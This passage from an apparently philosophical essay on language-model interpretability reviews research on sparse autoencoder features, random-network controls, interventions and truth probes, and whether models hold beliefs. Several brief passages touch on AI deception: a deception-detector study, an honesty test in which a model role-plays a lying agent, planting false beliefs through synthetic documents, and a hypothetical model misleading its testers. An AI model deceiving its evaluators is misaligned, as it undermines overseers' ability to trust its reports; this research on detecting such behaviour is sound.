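To see whether this could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known directions. Eighty could point anywhere in a 32-dimensional space, but the other twenty lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly in every run. The twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the autoencoders partly recovered the plane they lay in. So a model can have a definite structure that an autoencoder represents differently in each run. Gerasimov and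 colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make dictionaries more consistent, such as tying entries to typical examples in the data, putting features in a fixed order of importance, and merging dictionaries from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a version of merging in which they pooled the entries from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the entries most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. This dictionary contained far fewer unstable features and rebuilt activations almost as accurately as an ordinary one.

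But consistency across runs is evidence that a feature is in the model only if the runs could have disagreed. Paulo and Belrose discuss another team's work matching features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Every autoencoder in the collection that team used had started from the same random numbers, so some of the agreement may have come from the starting point. A method built to favour certain directions could also produce agreement that doesn't come from the model.

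### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Another check is to apply the method to a model that has learned nothing about language, where there should be nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the parameters with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations.

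The usual way to score a feature's interpretability is to have a language model describe the feature from examples. The language model then uses the description to judge whether marked words in new passages show where the feature was active. In the largest model, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one. The difference was clearer in the smallest models.

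Heap and colleagues ran another control that suggests why. They gave the trained model a new random code for a word each time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. An ordinary random network uses the same code for "security" wherever the word appears and passes it on in scrambled form, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "security" that is easy to describe correctly. By Dennett's standard, this could be a real pattern in the activations, because some words recur, but it comes from the text and would be there even if the network had not been trained.

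Random networks often did about as well as trained ones on two popular measures of quality, interpretability scores and how accurately the features rebuild the activations. A good result on either therefore does not show that the model learned a feature. Trained and random networks did differ in how many different words activated a feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract things, while most features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues call this range of words only a rough measure of abstraction.

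Stability from run to run also distinguishes a trained model from a random one. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, a control they named "dead salmon" after the fish in the brain scanner. Almost all the stable features disappeared, although many of the remaining features had good descriptions. Heap and colleagues also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues, who found much more meaningful structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. Single words explain less of a board position than of a sentence, so board games may be a better place to look for learned structure.

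In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder. Working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, they fixed the dictionary at its random starting directions and trained only the part that determines which entries activate. In another version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

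With one common design, an ordinary autoencoder explained 85% of the variance, the restricted version 79% and the fixed version 58%. With another design, the restricted version scored 0.88 for interpretability and the ordinary one 0.90. In a test of how well a single dictionary entry could pick out a concept such as a person's profession, the fixed and ordinary versions both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, one is likely to correlate with almost any concept.

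The restricted version is less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by 37 degrees. Since random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, an entry can turn to within about 53 degrees of any direction. For comparison, the seed studies counted two features as the same if they were within 45 degrees of each other. The restricted dictionary could therefore have learned a good deal about the model, so the fixed dictionary is the fairer control. The fixed dictionary was clearly worse at rebuilding activations, so learning the directions has some benefit, but the concept test showed no clear difference between fixed and learned directions.

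Korznikov and colleagues also showed that an autoencoder can miss features that are present. They made artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, some common and some very rare. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7 to 9% of the directions. The best found 43%, nearly all of them common. Unlike features in a language model, the artificial ones were independent. The result still shows why we cannot conclude that a model lacks a feature just because an autoencoder didn't find it.

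### Changing a feature and watching the output

A feature that is active whenever the text is in Arabic may have no effect on the output, just as a falling barometer has no effect on the weather. To find out, researchers run the model on some text, change the strength of the feature partway through and let the model finish. They may set the feature to zero, make it stronger, or give it the value it had on another text. If making the Arabic feature stronger on an English sentence makes the model continue in Arabic, the feature affected the output, since the text was the same with and without the change.

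This is why interventions are stronger evidence than correlation. A probe can find information in the activations that the model never uses, while an intervention tests whether later parts of the network respond to that information. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes using interventions to link a network to a simpler description of it, so that researchers do not tell "just-so" stories unconnected with what happens inside. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* also gives more weight to probes and interventions than to behaviour in arguing that language models represent grammatical structure. It adds that some of these representations hold across languages.

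Interventions can still mislead, because changing an activation may produce a state that the network never reaches by itself. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about this. Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can work by activating a dormant pathway that plays no part in normal processing. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way still lets us predict and control the model. Their reply is a good one if we only want control, but it doesn't show how the model normally works.

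A successful intervention also means less if we searched through many to find it. Korznikov and colleagues used a test that tries to change a model's output so that it places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. A training procedure chooses which of the dictionary entries active on "Paris" to replace with their values on "Tokyo". The ordinary autoencoder scored about 0.72, the restricted version 0.73, and even the fixed random dictionary around 0.6. The training procedure can find a useful combination of entries in almost any large dictionary, so the score only partly reflects the features.

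### A map from any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines an extreme case of this problem. When a model is given the text "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", we expect it to continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this uses one inner variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

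To test whether a model works this way, researchers look for a map that picks out the part of the activation holding the variable. They run the model on two sentences, one in which the first person gives and one in which the second does, and copy that part from one run into the other. If they have found the variable, the model should now name the wrong person. The share of swaps that have the predicted effect measures how well the algorithm fits the model.

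Most researchers allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the activation. Sutter and colleagues also tried flexible maps that were themselves neural networks, and these scored 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In Pythia 410M, the most flexible map had nearly perfect scores throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The linear map did poorly at first and improved roughly as the model did.

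They also proved that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every input produces a different activation at each layer and that activations at each layer can lead to every possible output. The activation then identifies the input, so the map can look up the value of the algorithm's variable and, after a swap, supply an activation that leads to the required output. The map supplies the algorithm, just as the table supplied the game of chess in the example of the warming rock.

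The flexible maps handled new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. They had apparently learned about particular names instead of a variable that the model uses for every name. Projectibility therefore does rule out some bad maps, if the new cases are different enough from the training cases.

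Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Total description length offers at least a partial answer, because a lookup table grows with every new input, while a single direction stays the same size. But when two maps have descriptions of about the same length, the choice of coding language can determine which is shorter, as it could with Dennett's noisiest frames. Researchers studying probes discussed similar measures years earlier without agreeing on one.

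### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Limiting the map can still leave more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part of it that connects inputs to output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 across all 85 circuits.

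They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for them in the network. One can compute XOR, for example, as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Using interventions, they found 159 perfect ways to locate one algorithm or the other in the network, including at least one for each.

As the network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

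These numbers make the problem look worse than it is in some ways. Méloux and colleagues count two circuits as different even if the only difference is one connection that has no effect. They also test each circuit with the rest of the network removed, which shows what the circuit can do alone but not whether the whole network relies on it. Two circuits may both be real if one is a backup for the other. It is also unsurprising that many interpretations fit XOR, because it has only four possible inputs. Its complete behaviour takes four bits to write down, while picking out one of 45,500 interpretations takes more than fifteen.

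A language model has far more behaviour to explain than a small model does, and each new case could rule out some explanations. But it also has far more parts from which to build explanations. Nobody can list all the circuits in a large model, so we do not know which effect is larger. Méloux and colleagues suggest that anyone who expects the problem to go away in larger models should show why.

### Mine and yours, or black and white

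In the cases so far, the method supplied the features. With a probe, researchers must also choose a concept to look for, and an experiment with the board game Othello shows how much the result depends on that choice. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of legal Othello moves, without ever showing it a board. They tried to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly and small neural networks did well, so the model seemed to represent the board in a complicated, non-linear way.

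Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) probed for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. In the later layers, their linear probes were right more than 99% of the time, compared with about 75% for black and white. Even a probe that recognised the empty squares but guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%, because a little under half the squares are empty on average over a game.

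Some simple algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then the disc's colour, counting black as 1 and white as −1, is

c = m × t.

If black and white are equally often the side to move, neither m nor t alone gives any information about c, and no weighted sum of the two does any better. This is XOR again, written as multiplication. A small neural network can compute c from the activation, but a linear probe cannot.

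The same kind of probe failed on the same model when it used "black" and "white", so the researchers' choice of "mine" and "yours" did not create the result. Dividing the board into "mine" and "yours" also suits the rules of Othello. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, which is one rule for both players if discs are "mine" or "yours" but two rules if they are black or white. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added a direction to the activation to change discs from "yours" to "mine", the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

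"Black" and "white" are still accurate descriptions, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two schemes, as between Fahrenheit and Celsius. But "mine" and "yours" are easier to read from the activations, so by Millhouse's test they are the more real pattern. The case also shows that a failed probe does little to prove a representation is absent. For a time, the evidence suggested that this model had no simple representation of the board, but it had one in terms nobody had tried.

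### Which tests do features pass?

| Test | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Shortens the record of activations (Dennett) | Passed by a modest margin, but features of random networks may pass too |
| Holds for new inputs | Stable features pass on new text, while flexible maps fail on new names |
| Reappears in a new run | Passed by about half to two-thirds of features with good settings, and by almost none with bad ones |
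| Helps explain the output (Wallace) | Stable features pass as a group, but researchers have tested few of them individually |
| Has a short key to its content (Millhouse) | Passed by "mine" and "yours", failed by flexible maps |
| No cheaper description does the same work (Ladyman and Ross) | Untested in large models, and rival circuits tie in small ones |

On this evidence, many features are real patterns in the model. The best candidates reappear in independent runs, disappear when the network's weights are random, and change the output in the expected way on new inputs. Few individual features have gone through all three tests, and the models in these studies are small by current standards. A whole dictionary is a much weaker candidate, because it includes some entries that depend on the starting point and leaves out features that another run would find.

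Dennett would not be surprised that two dictionaries can be equally good. But most of the differences between them seem milder than the disagreement between Brown and Jones. Where two dictionaries describe the same region with different axes, we can at least approximately translate one into the other, and they need not conflict about anything the model does. They can still differ in their errors, since each may leave out something that the other captures.

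Researchers could tell which kind of disagreement they have by using each dictionary to predict the effects of the same interventions. If the predictions agreed, the dictionaries would differ only as Davidson's two temperature scales do. If the predictions disagreed and each dictionary was right equally often, the disagreement would be like the one over Ella, except that researchers could rerun every disputed case and change one thing at a time.

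## Do features that track truth amount to beliefs?

A feature can pass all of these tests and represent only an object, such as a bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. It was active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text mentioning it in any language. When the researchers fixed the feature's strength at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz draw on a strict test for representation, under which a feature represents the bridge only if it helps cause what the model writes about the bridge and its use explains why the model does well. This feature does well on that test, but it isn't a belief,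 because "the Golden Gate Bridge" is neither true nor false.

### From concepts to attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that finding concepts in a model is not enough to understand it. If features for killing and for humans are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know the whole proposition, we don't know the model's attitude to it. A model that represents an earthquake in Lisbon may believe it has happened, want it to happen or suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought log", a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes.

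Chalmers takes the form of this problem from the interpretationists. Davidson asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings together from the stranger's behaviour alone. David Lewis instead imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody has ever known that much about a person, but researchers can come close with a language model. Chalmers keeps the aim of finding a system's beliefs and desires from facts stated without mentioning either, and like Lewis he lets the interpreter look inside the system.

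Chalmers also widens the notion of an attitude to include "generalized" attitudes, such as a thermostat's representing the temperature as 60 degrees and aiming at 70. Researchers can then start work without first deciding whether machines have minds, but they still need a way to tell which entries in the log are beliefs.

### Four conditions for a truth tag

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking for a truth tag, an internal mark that distinguishes sentences the model takes to be true from those it takes to be false, and that the model uses to work out what to write.

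Researchers look inside language models because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work for models. For example, an economist can pay a forecaster 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't, where x is the probability of rain that she announces. If she thinks the probability is q, her expected payment is highest when she announces x = q, so she has a reason to be honest. A language model can't collect the money, and it's unclear whether money would motivate it.

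Some critics think it is pointless to look for beliefs in a language model because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, and in the process they came to track the truth.

Researchers usually use a truth probe to look for features that track truth. They run a model on many sentences labelled true or false, record its activations, and train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for treating what such a probe finds as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

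Accuracy means that the tag should mostly be right on matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, such as whether China is bigger than the Vatican, but need not be right about this morning's weather. This restriction matters because a probe that read a model's beliefs perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes, and so would score below 100%.

Coherence requires the tags on different sentences to fit together. If the probe gives "Lyon is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Lyon is not in France" about 0.1, and it should not give "Lyon is in France and has two rivers" more than 0.9. Coherence proves little without the other conditions, since an accurate record of a consistent flat-earther's beliefs would also be coherent.

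Uniformity means that the same feature should track truth across different subjects. A probe that succeeds only with sentences about cities may have found a feature that tracks whether a city is paired with the right country, which would not help distinguish true from false sentences about arithmetic.

The use condition requires the model to rely on the tag when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by changing the tag on a sentence from "true" to "false" and checking whether the model stops asserting the sentence and stops drawing conclusions from it. This condition rules out features that correlate with truth but that the model doesn't use.

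A tag can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, so it can be more or less like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein also require the tag to be useful to researchers, and would not count one that nobody could easily interpret or measure. This requirement is sensible for measurement, but as a condition on having beliefs it would raise the same problem as Nozick's Martians, because whether a model believed anything would depend on how clever its observers were.

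### Why "not" misled the early probes

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) recount how truth probes developed. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on affirmative statements and got good results. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that the classifiers failed on negated statements, so they had not learned to detect truth in general. Marks and Tegmark (2024) had more success. They argued that large enough models represent truth in a clear linear structure, and that a direction found with one set of sentences also works on others. They also argued that changing the activations can make a model treat a true statement as false, or the reverse. Bürger and colleagues (2024) concluded that there are two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one whose meaning depends on whether the sentence contains a negation.

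Some algebra shows why two directions would have misled the early probes. Let τ be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. In a simplified version of the two-direction account, the part of an activation that varies with truth is

τg + τp h,

where g is the general truth direction and h is the one that depends on negation. The product τp has a simple meaning, because it is 1 whenever the sentence would be true without the "not". "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τp = 1, and Paris is indeed in France.

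In affirmative sentences τ and τp are always equal, so a probe trained only on those can't separate the two directions and will tend to learn their sum, g + h. If the directions are at right angles, the probe's score for a sentence is

τ(|g|² + p|h|²).

For negated sentences this becomes τ(|g|² − |h|²). If g and h are equally strong, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If h is stronger, the probe gets every negated sentence wrong. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences fixes this because the h part averages out. So the early failures may reflect the choice of training sentences more than the models, as with "black" and "white" in Othello.

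Friedman and Duede think a second truth direction would make models quite unlike us, since people don't seem to have a separate way of representing truth that they use only in a few cases. But the second direction may have an ordinary use in handling negation. To work out whether "Paris is not in France" is true, it helps to know first whether Paris is in France.

Bao and colleagues (2025) tested truth directions on logically altered sentences and on question answering, and Friedman and Duede count these results among those suggesting that many of the early problems can be overcome. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) reports that Karvonen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language, not just whether a sentence is true. Researchers have used these "activation oracles"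 to uncover misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced. But an oracle is a large network with its own knowledge, so it could supply part of the answer itself, as the most flexible maps did for networks with random weights.

A probe that accurately sorts true sentences from false ones may still be detecting something other than truth. In most test sets, the true sentences are also reasonable, widely known and accepted by experts, and Friedman and Duede point out that the probe might have found any of these properties instead. Researchers can separate some of them from truth by testing popular misconceptions. Expert opinion is harder to separate, because on most subjects what experts write is the model's best evidence of what is true. Testing facts on which experts have no opinion, such as which cup in a story hides the coin, would help.

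The least settled condition is whether models use a truth tag to determine what they write. Marks and Tegmark's interventions suggest that they do at least sometimes, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence on systematic use inconclusive.

### Good representations, unsettled dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein are much more confident that language models represent the world in some way. Different leading theories of representation require inner states to carry information, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they stand for, or come from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five requirements.

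One of the experiments they cite comes close to finding degrees of belief. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict symbols from a source that switches between hidden states. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and revise it after every symbol. The researchers found these probabilities laid out geometrically in the networks' activations, even where the ideal arrangement was a complicated fractal. The networks' only information about the hidden states came from the symbols.

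These networks had no desires, however, and on many accounts that means they could not have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire together. To believe that the shop is open is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were open and your other beliefs were true. By this definition, a system without goals has no beliefs, even if its truth tags are perfect.

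Agents that write software have something more like goals. They draw up a plan, edit files, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein list three complications: the user sets the goal, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and an agent's training, system instructions and user requests may conflict. The first complication seems weak, since employees also pursue goals that someone else has set.

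They regard instability as the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to attribute one set of beliefs and goals to the model. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a different short-lived agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes write what it does not believe. A good truth tag could help decide between these replies. If the tag on a sentence changed along with the answers, that would favour many agents, and if it stayed the same while the answers changed, that would favour one agent that isn't always sincere.

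### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede think researchers are wrong to start with inner states. They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. You accept a claim when you treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not you believe it. An engineer designing a bridge may accept that every lane will be full of lorries, although she believes this will hardly ever happen. What people accept varies with the task and the stakes, but their beliefs should depend on the evidence and stay the same across tasks.

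A state of acceptance could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions to some extent. The engineer's assumption guides her calculations, has to fit her other assumptions, and could come up in many kinds of work. Many things people accept are also true. So Friedman and Duede argue that sorting sentences into true and false with a probe is too coarse to show which attitude a model has. To find out, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence and watch what the model does.

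They propose doing this systematically, by varying the model's training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They want the tests to be severe, meaning that a model would almost certainly fail them if the hypothesis were false. One of their examples is a study by Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then let them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated or read about such questions, both their stated views and their choices shifted.

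Friedman and Duede say we can learn from this result without deciding whether the models believed anything. That is true if we only want to predict what a model will do after a long conversation. But the result doesn't separate belief from acceptance either. A model that shifts after reading could be responding to evidence or to a new context, so behavioural experiments need to be designed as carefully as probes.

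Researchers could also run a probe in all these settings, raising the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, then changing the evidence while keeping the stakes the same. A tag that changed only with the evidence would look like belief, while one that changed with the stakes would look like acceptance. Friedman and Duede doubt that existing probes could do this and note that designing the right data would be a research project in itself. Their argument is therefore strong against a single reading in one setting but weaker against probes in general.

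### Role-play

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) side with Dennett on what a belief is. They think an explicit inner representation might be enough for a belief but isn't necessary. So if nobody ever found an internal tag for truth in models, it would not follow that models have no beliefs.

They find beliefs hard to attribute to language models for practical reasons. We can usually guess that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and then infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. A chatbot also acts mainly by writing, so we can't easily check whether what it does matches what it says.

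Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying. In one test from MASK, a set of prompts for measuring honesty, the model has to play a Secret Service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's ramrod posture and adrenaline. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It seems to have been writing fiction, and writing dialogue for a character who lies is not lying. But asking about the prompts may have made the model suspicious, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

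Another prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. After the MASK prompts, Gemini almost always went back to calling itself Gemini when the user told it to stop role-playing. After the Qwen prompt, it was very hard to get it to stop calling itself Qwen. A prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first Qwen prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. If they are right, a researcher who labelled Gemini's claims to be Qwen as lies would be training a lie detector on sincere statements.

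Researchers can try to plant a belief in a model by training it on invented documents that all treat a false claim as fact. Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that the model does not always come to believe the claim, especially if it is implausible. Researchers therefore still have to check whether the model believes it, using the same methods they would use for any other belief.

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, objects to treating all of a model's apparent beliefs as role-play, because role-play normally requires a player. An actor can make Hamlet sound angry because the actor really intends to and knows how angry people talk. If nothing in the model has beliefs or intentions, we need another explanation of why its characters stay so consistent while they search the web, take in new information and cooperate with other agents. Shevlin accepts that imitating human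 text might explain the rambling of early models, which was more like a story several people write in turn without seeing the whole. He finds this explanation much less convincing for current assistants.

### Usefulness and degrees

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues at Leiden University think that the search for what a model really believes rests on a mistake. Their paper *Large Language Models* (2023) draws on Dennett and Rorty. In their view, we attribute mental states to one another because it helps us predict behaviour, and we can justify attributing them to language models in the same way. The justification depends on how useful the attribution is, not on whether the states are actual properties of the system. Scientists may still refuse to attribute mental states to language models, because they also want their descriptions to be simple, to cover many cases and to agree with other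 theories.

This explains why a programmer and a neuroscientist can reasonably describe the same model differently. It is less convincing as a reason to stop asking what is inside the model. Van Dijk and colleagues say that we are always confined to the behaviour of other agents, but researchers can read a model's activations and change them. Van Dijk and colleagues don't object to this work, and they expect it to find correlates of mental states. But if changing a truth tag reliably changed what a model asserted and did, "correlate" would be too weak a word.

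Shevlin suggests that we stop treating belief as all or nothing. Human beliefs vary widely. We gain and lose beliefs about where our glasses are without noticing, while political beliefs are tied to our emotions and friendships. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but often don't work out what this would imply, such as who made the switch and why. Some philosophers place the delusion halfway between belief and imagination. Shevlin proposes rating states on several scales, which might include how far they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other states in reasoning, and how much emotion they carry. A language model's states might score high for reasoning and low for emotion, while a chess computer's would be confined to chess.

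Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions also come in degrees, so the two proposals fit together well. Ratings are more informative than a yes or no, but they don't remove every disagreement. Someone who thinks a belief must guide action will give no credit to a state that doesn't, even if it scores well on everything else.

### A depot that is closed on Mondays

These views differ on an invented case in which a language model plans deliveries for a company. The model tells drivers that the Leeds depot is closed on Mondays, never sends a lorry there that day, and pays for storage elsewhere. Researchers test it in 200 settings and find no exception. Yet a truth probe classifies the sentence "The Leeds depot is closed on Mondays" as false every time they run it.

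The probe may have misread the model's tag. Suppose it reads the tag correctly on 95% of sentences, and the model acts against its tag on only five sentences in 1,000. A test of 1,000 sentences would then produce about fifty conflicts caused by probe errors and five real ones, so more than nine in ten would be false alarms. Let us therefore assume that several new probes, trained on different sentences, all agree that the tag is "false".

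The results from the 200 settings also apply only to settings of the same kind. If the researchers chose the 200 at random, they can be 95% confident that exceptions occur in fewer than 1.5% of such settings. But if every prompt included the company's standing instructions, the results don't show what the model would do without those instructions.

| View | Conclusion so far | What would change it |
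|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance (Smith and colleagues) | The model believes the depot is closed, since this predicts what it does | A new setting, perhaps without the instructions, in which "it believes the depot is open" predicts better |
| Four conditions (Herrmann and Levinstein) | The tag fails on use for this sentence, so it is doubtful as a record of belief | Changing the tag and finding that the model's plans change too |
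| Representationalism (Goldstein and Levinstein discuss it) | Undecided: some other inner state may be doing the work of a belief | Finding a state that means the depot is closed and drives the planning |
| Thought logging (Chalmers) | There may be two attitudes to record, such as a working assumption that the depot is closed and a low credence that it is | Evidence that a single attitude explains both the tag and the plans |
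| Behaviour first (Friedman and Duede) | The model may believe that the depot is closed or only accept it | Varying the stakes and the evidence separately |
| Pragmatism (van Dijk and colleagues) | The dispatcher has good reason to say that the model believes it | A purpose, such as a safety audit, that another description serves better |
| Graded belief (Shevlin) | The state is like a belief in guiding action, but nobody has rated it on the other scales | Measuring how it responds to evidence and combines with other states |

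Two experiments would do most to narrow the disagreement. In the first, the researchers change the tag to "true" and run the model again. If its answer stays the same, the model probably isn't using the tag here. If it starts to tell drivers that the depot is open, it was using the tag, perhaps to say the opposite of what it took to be true. In the second, they remove the company's instructions and ask where to send urgent medicine on a Monday, then separately show the model a photograph of lorries unloading in Leeds that day. A model that had only accepted the claim for the sake of the job should drop it once the instructions are gone, while a model that believed the claim should keep it until it sees the photograph.

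Until someone runs these experiments, the better-supported conclusion is that the model believes the depot is closed, because 200 consistent choices are stronger evidence than a tag with no known role in those choices. But if the model had a reason to mislead its testers, its behavior in front of them would be a poor guide to its beliefs, and a tag that had already proved useful on many other sentences might be the best evidence available.

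## Do real features dissolve the dispute with Fodor or relocate it?

Suppose researchers run both experiments on the delivery model and then find the state that drives its plans. Changing this state from "closed" to "open" makes the model send lorries to Leeds on Mondays, and changing it back stops them. Fodor could say that the researchers have found the belief. Dennett could say that the model's 200 decisions had already shown what it believed, and that the researchers have now learned how it works. Both would agree about every measurement, so it is unclear whether they still disagree about anything.

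### Dissolution: both patterns are real

Someone who thinks the dispute is over could argue as follows.

1. The same criterion settles whether a pattern is real at every level, from activations to behaviour.
2. Beliefs meet it, because ascribing them helps us predict and explain behaviour.
3. Some features meet it, because they help us predict and explain what happens inside a network.
4. Dennett and Fodor disagreed only about whether beliefs are real.
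5. So beliefs and features are both real, and nothing is left to dispute.

Wallace gives good grounds for using one criterion throughout. He thinks what exists depends on the scale of the description. Physicists talk about fluids at large scales and atoms at small ones, and normally not about both at once. Saying that beliefs exist only at certain scales and in certain circumstances doesn't give them second-class status, because physicists have to say the same about atoms.

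Dennett and Fodor disagreed about more than whether beliefs are real. Fodor also claimed that beliefs have inner vehicles, that these vehicles act as separate causes, and that they have parts as sentences do. Accepting that every belief and every stable feature is real doesn't settle whether any of these claims is true. Similarly, physicists who accepted that both fluids and molecules exist still had to work out how the behaviour of fluids follows from that of molecules.

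The argument does support Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's point that failing to find a truth tag would not show that a model has no beliefs.

### Relocation: the question is how they match

A different argument keeps the dispute alive but changes its subject.

1. Beliefs are patterns in what a system does, while features are patterns in its activations.
2. Both patterns can be real whether they match closely, loosely or not at all.
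3. Fodor holds that a system has a belief only if the two match in the right way, and that the match explains why ascribing the belief works. Dennett holds that a system can have the belief without such a match.
4. So Dennett and Fodor still disagree when both patterns turn out to be real, and they disagree about the match.

The argument separates two questions that had been conflated under the word "real": whether a given system contains inner states that match beliefs, and whether a system without such states could still have beliefs. Experiments can address the first. The second is about what belief is, and no experiment on a system that does contain such states will answer it. One could therefore be partly right to object that the dispute is unchanged, since Fodor always asked for inner states that match beliefs, but the argument does make clear which part of it is empirical.

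Fodor needs beliefs to match a system's computational states, but they need not match its cells or transistors. He identifies inner sentences by their role in a computation, so brains made of quite different materials could contain the same one. His demand for a match is therefore compatible with the view, which Wallace traces to a 1974 paper of Fodor's, that the generalisations of sciences such as psychology cannot feasibly be derived from physics. For a neural network, this makes features a more promising place to look for a match than the wiring of the chips.

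The match between inner states and beliefs also has to be harder to fake than the one between the warming rock and the game of chess. Fodor therefore needs a short key that works for new cases, and changing an inner state should have the same effects as changing the corresponding belief.

### Vindication: Fodor predicted this

Fodor's supporters could go further and say that interpretability research has proved him right.

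1. Fodor predicted that believers contain inner states that carry content and cause behaviour.
2. Researchers have found such states in language models by changing them and watching the output.
3. Language models have beliefs, or states close enough to beliefs to test the prediction.
4. So Fodor was right, at least about language models.

Interventions have given Fodor some of what he asked for, and they count heavily against the view that content plays no part in how these systems work. But a successful prediction favours one theory over another only if the other theory made it less likely, and Dennett also expected plenty of structure in the head. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Dennett would have given a 90% chance to finding some states with content and effects, and Fodor 95%. Finding them would then hardly favour Fodor. Finding a separate state for almost every belief would favour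 him much more. If Fodor gave that an 80% chance and Dennett 10%, it would multiply the odds in Fodor's favour by eight.

A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is therefore weak evidence for Fodor's theory of belief. Better evidence would be states that stand for whole propositions, that researchers can change one at a time, and that cause one another because of their form.

### Two museum guides

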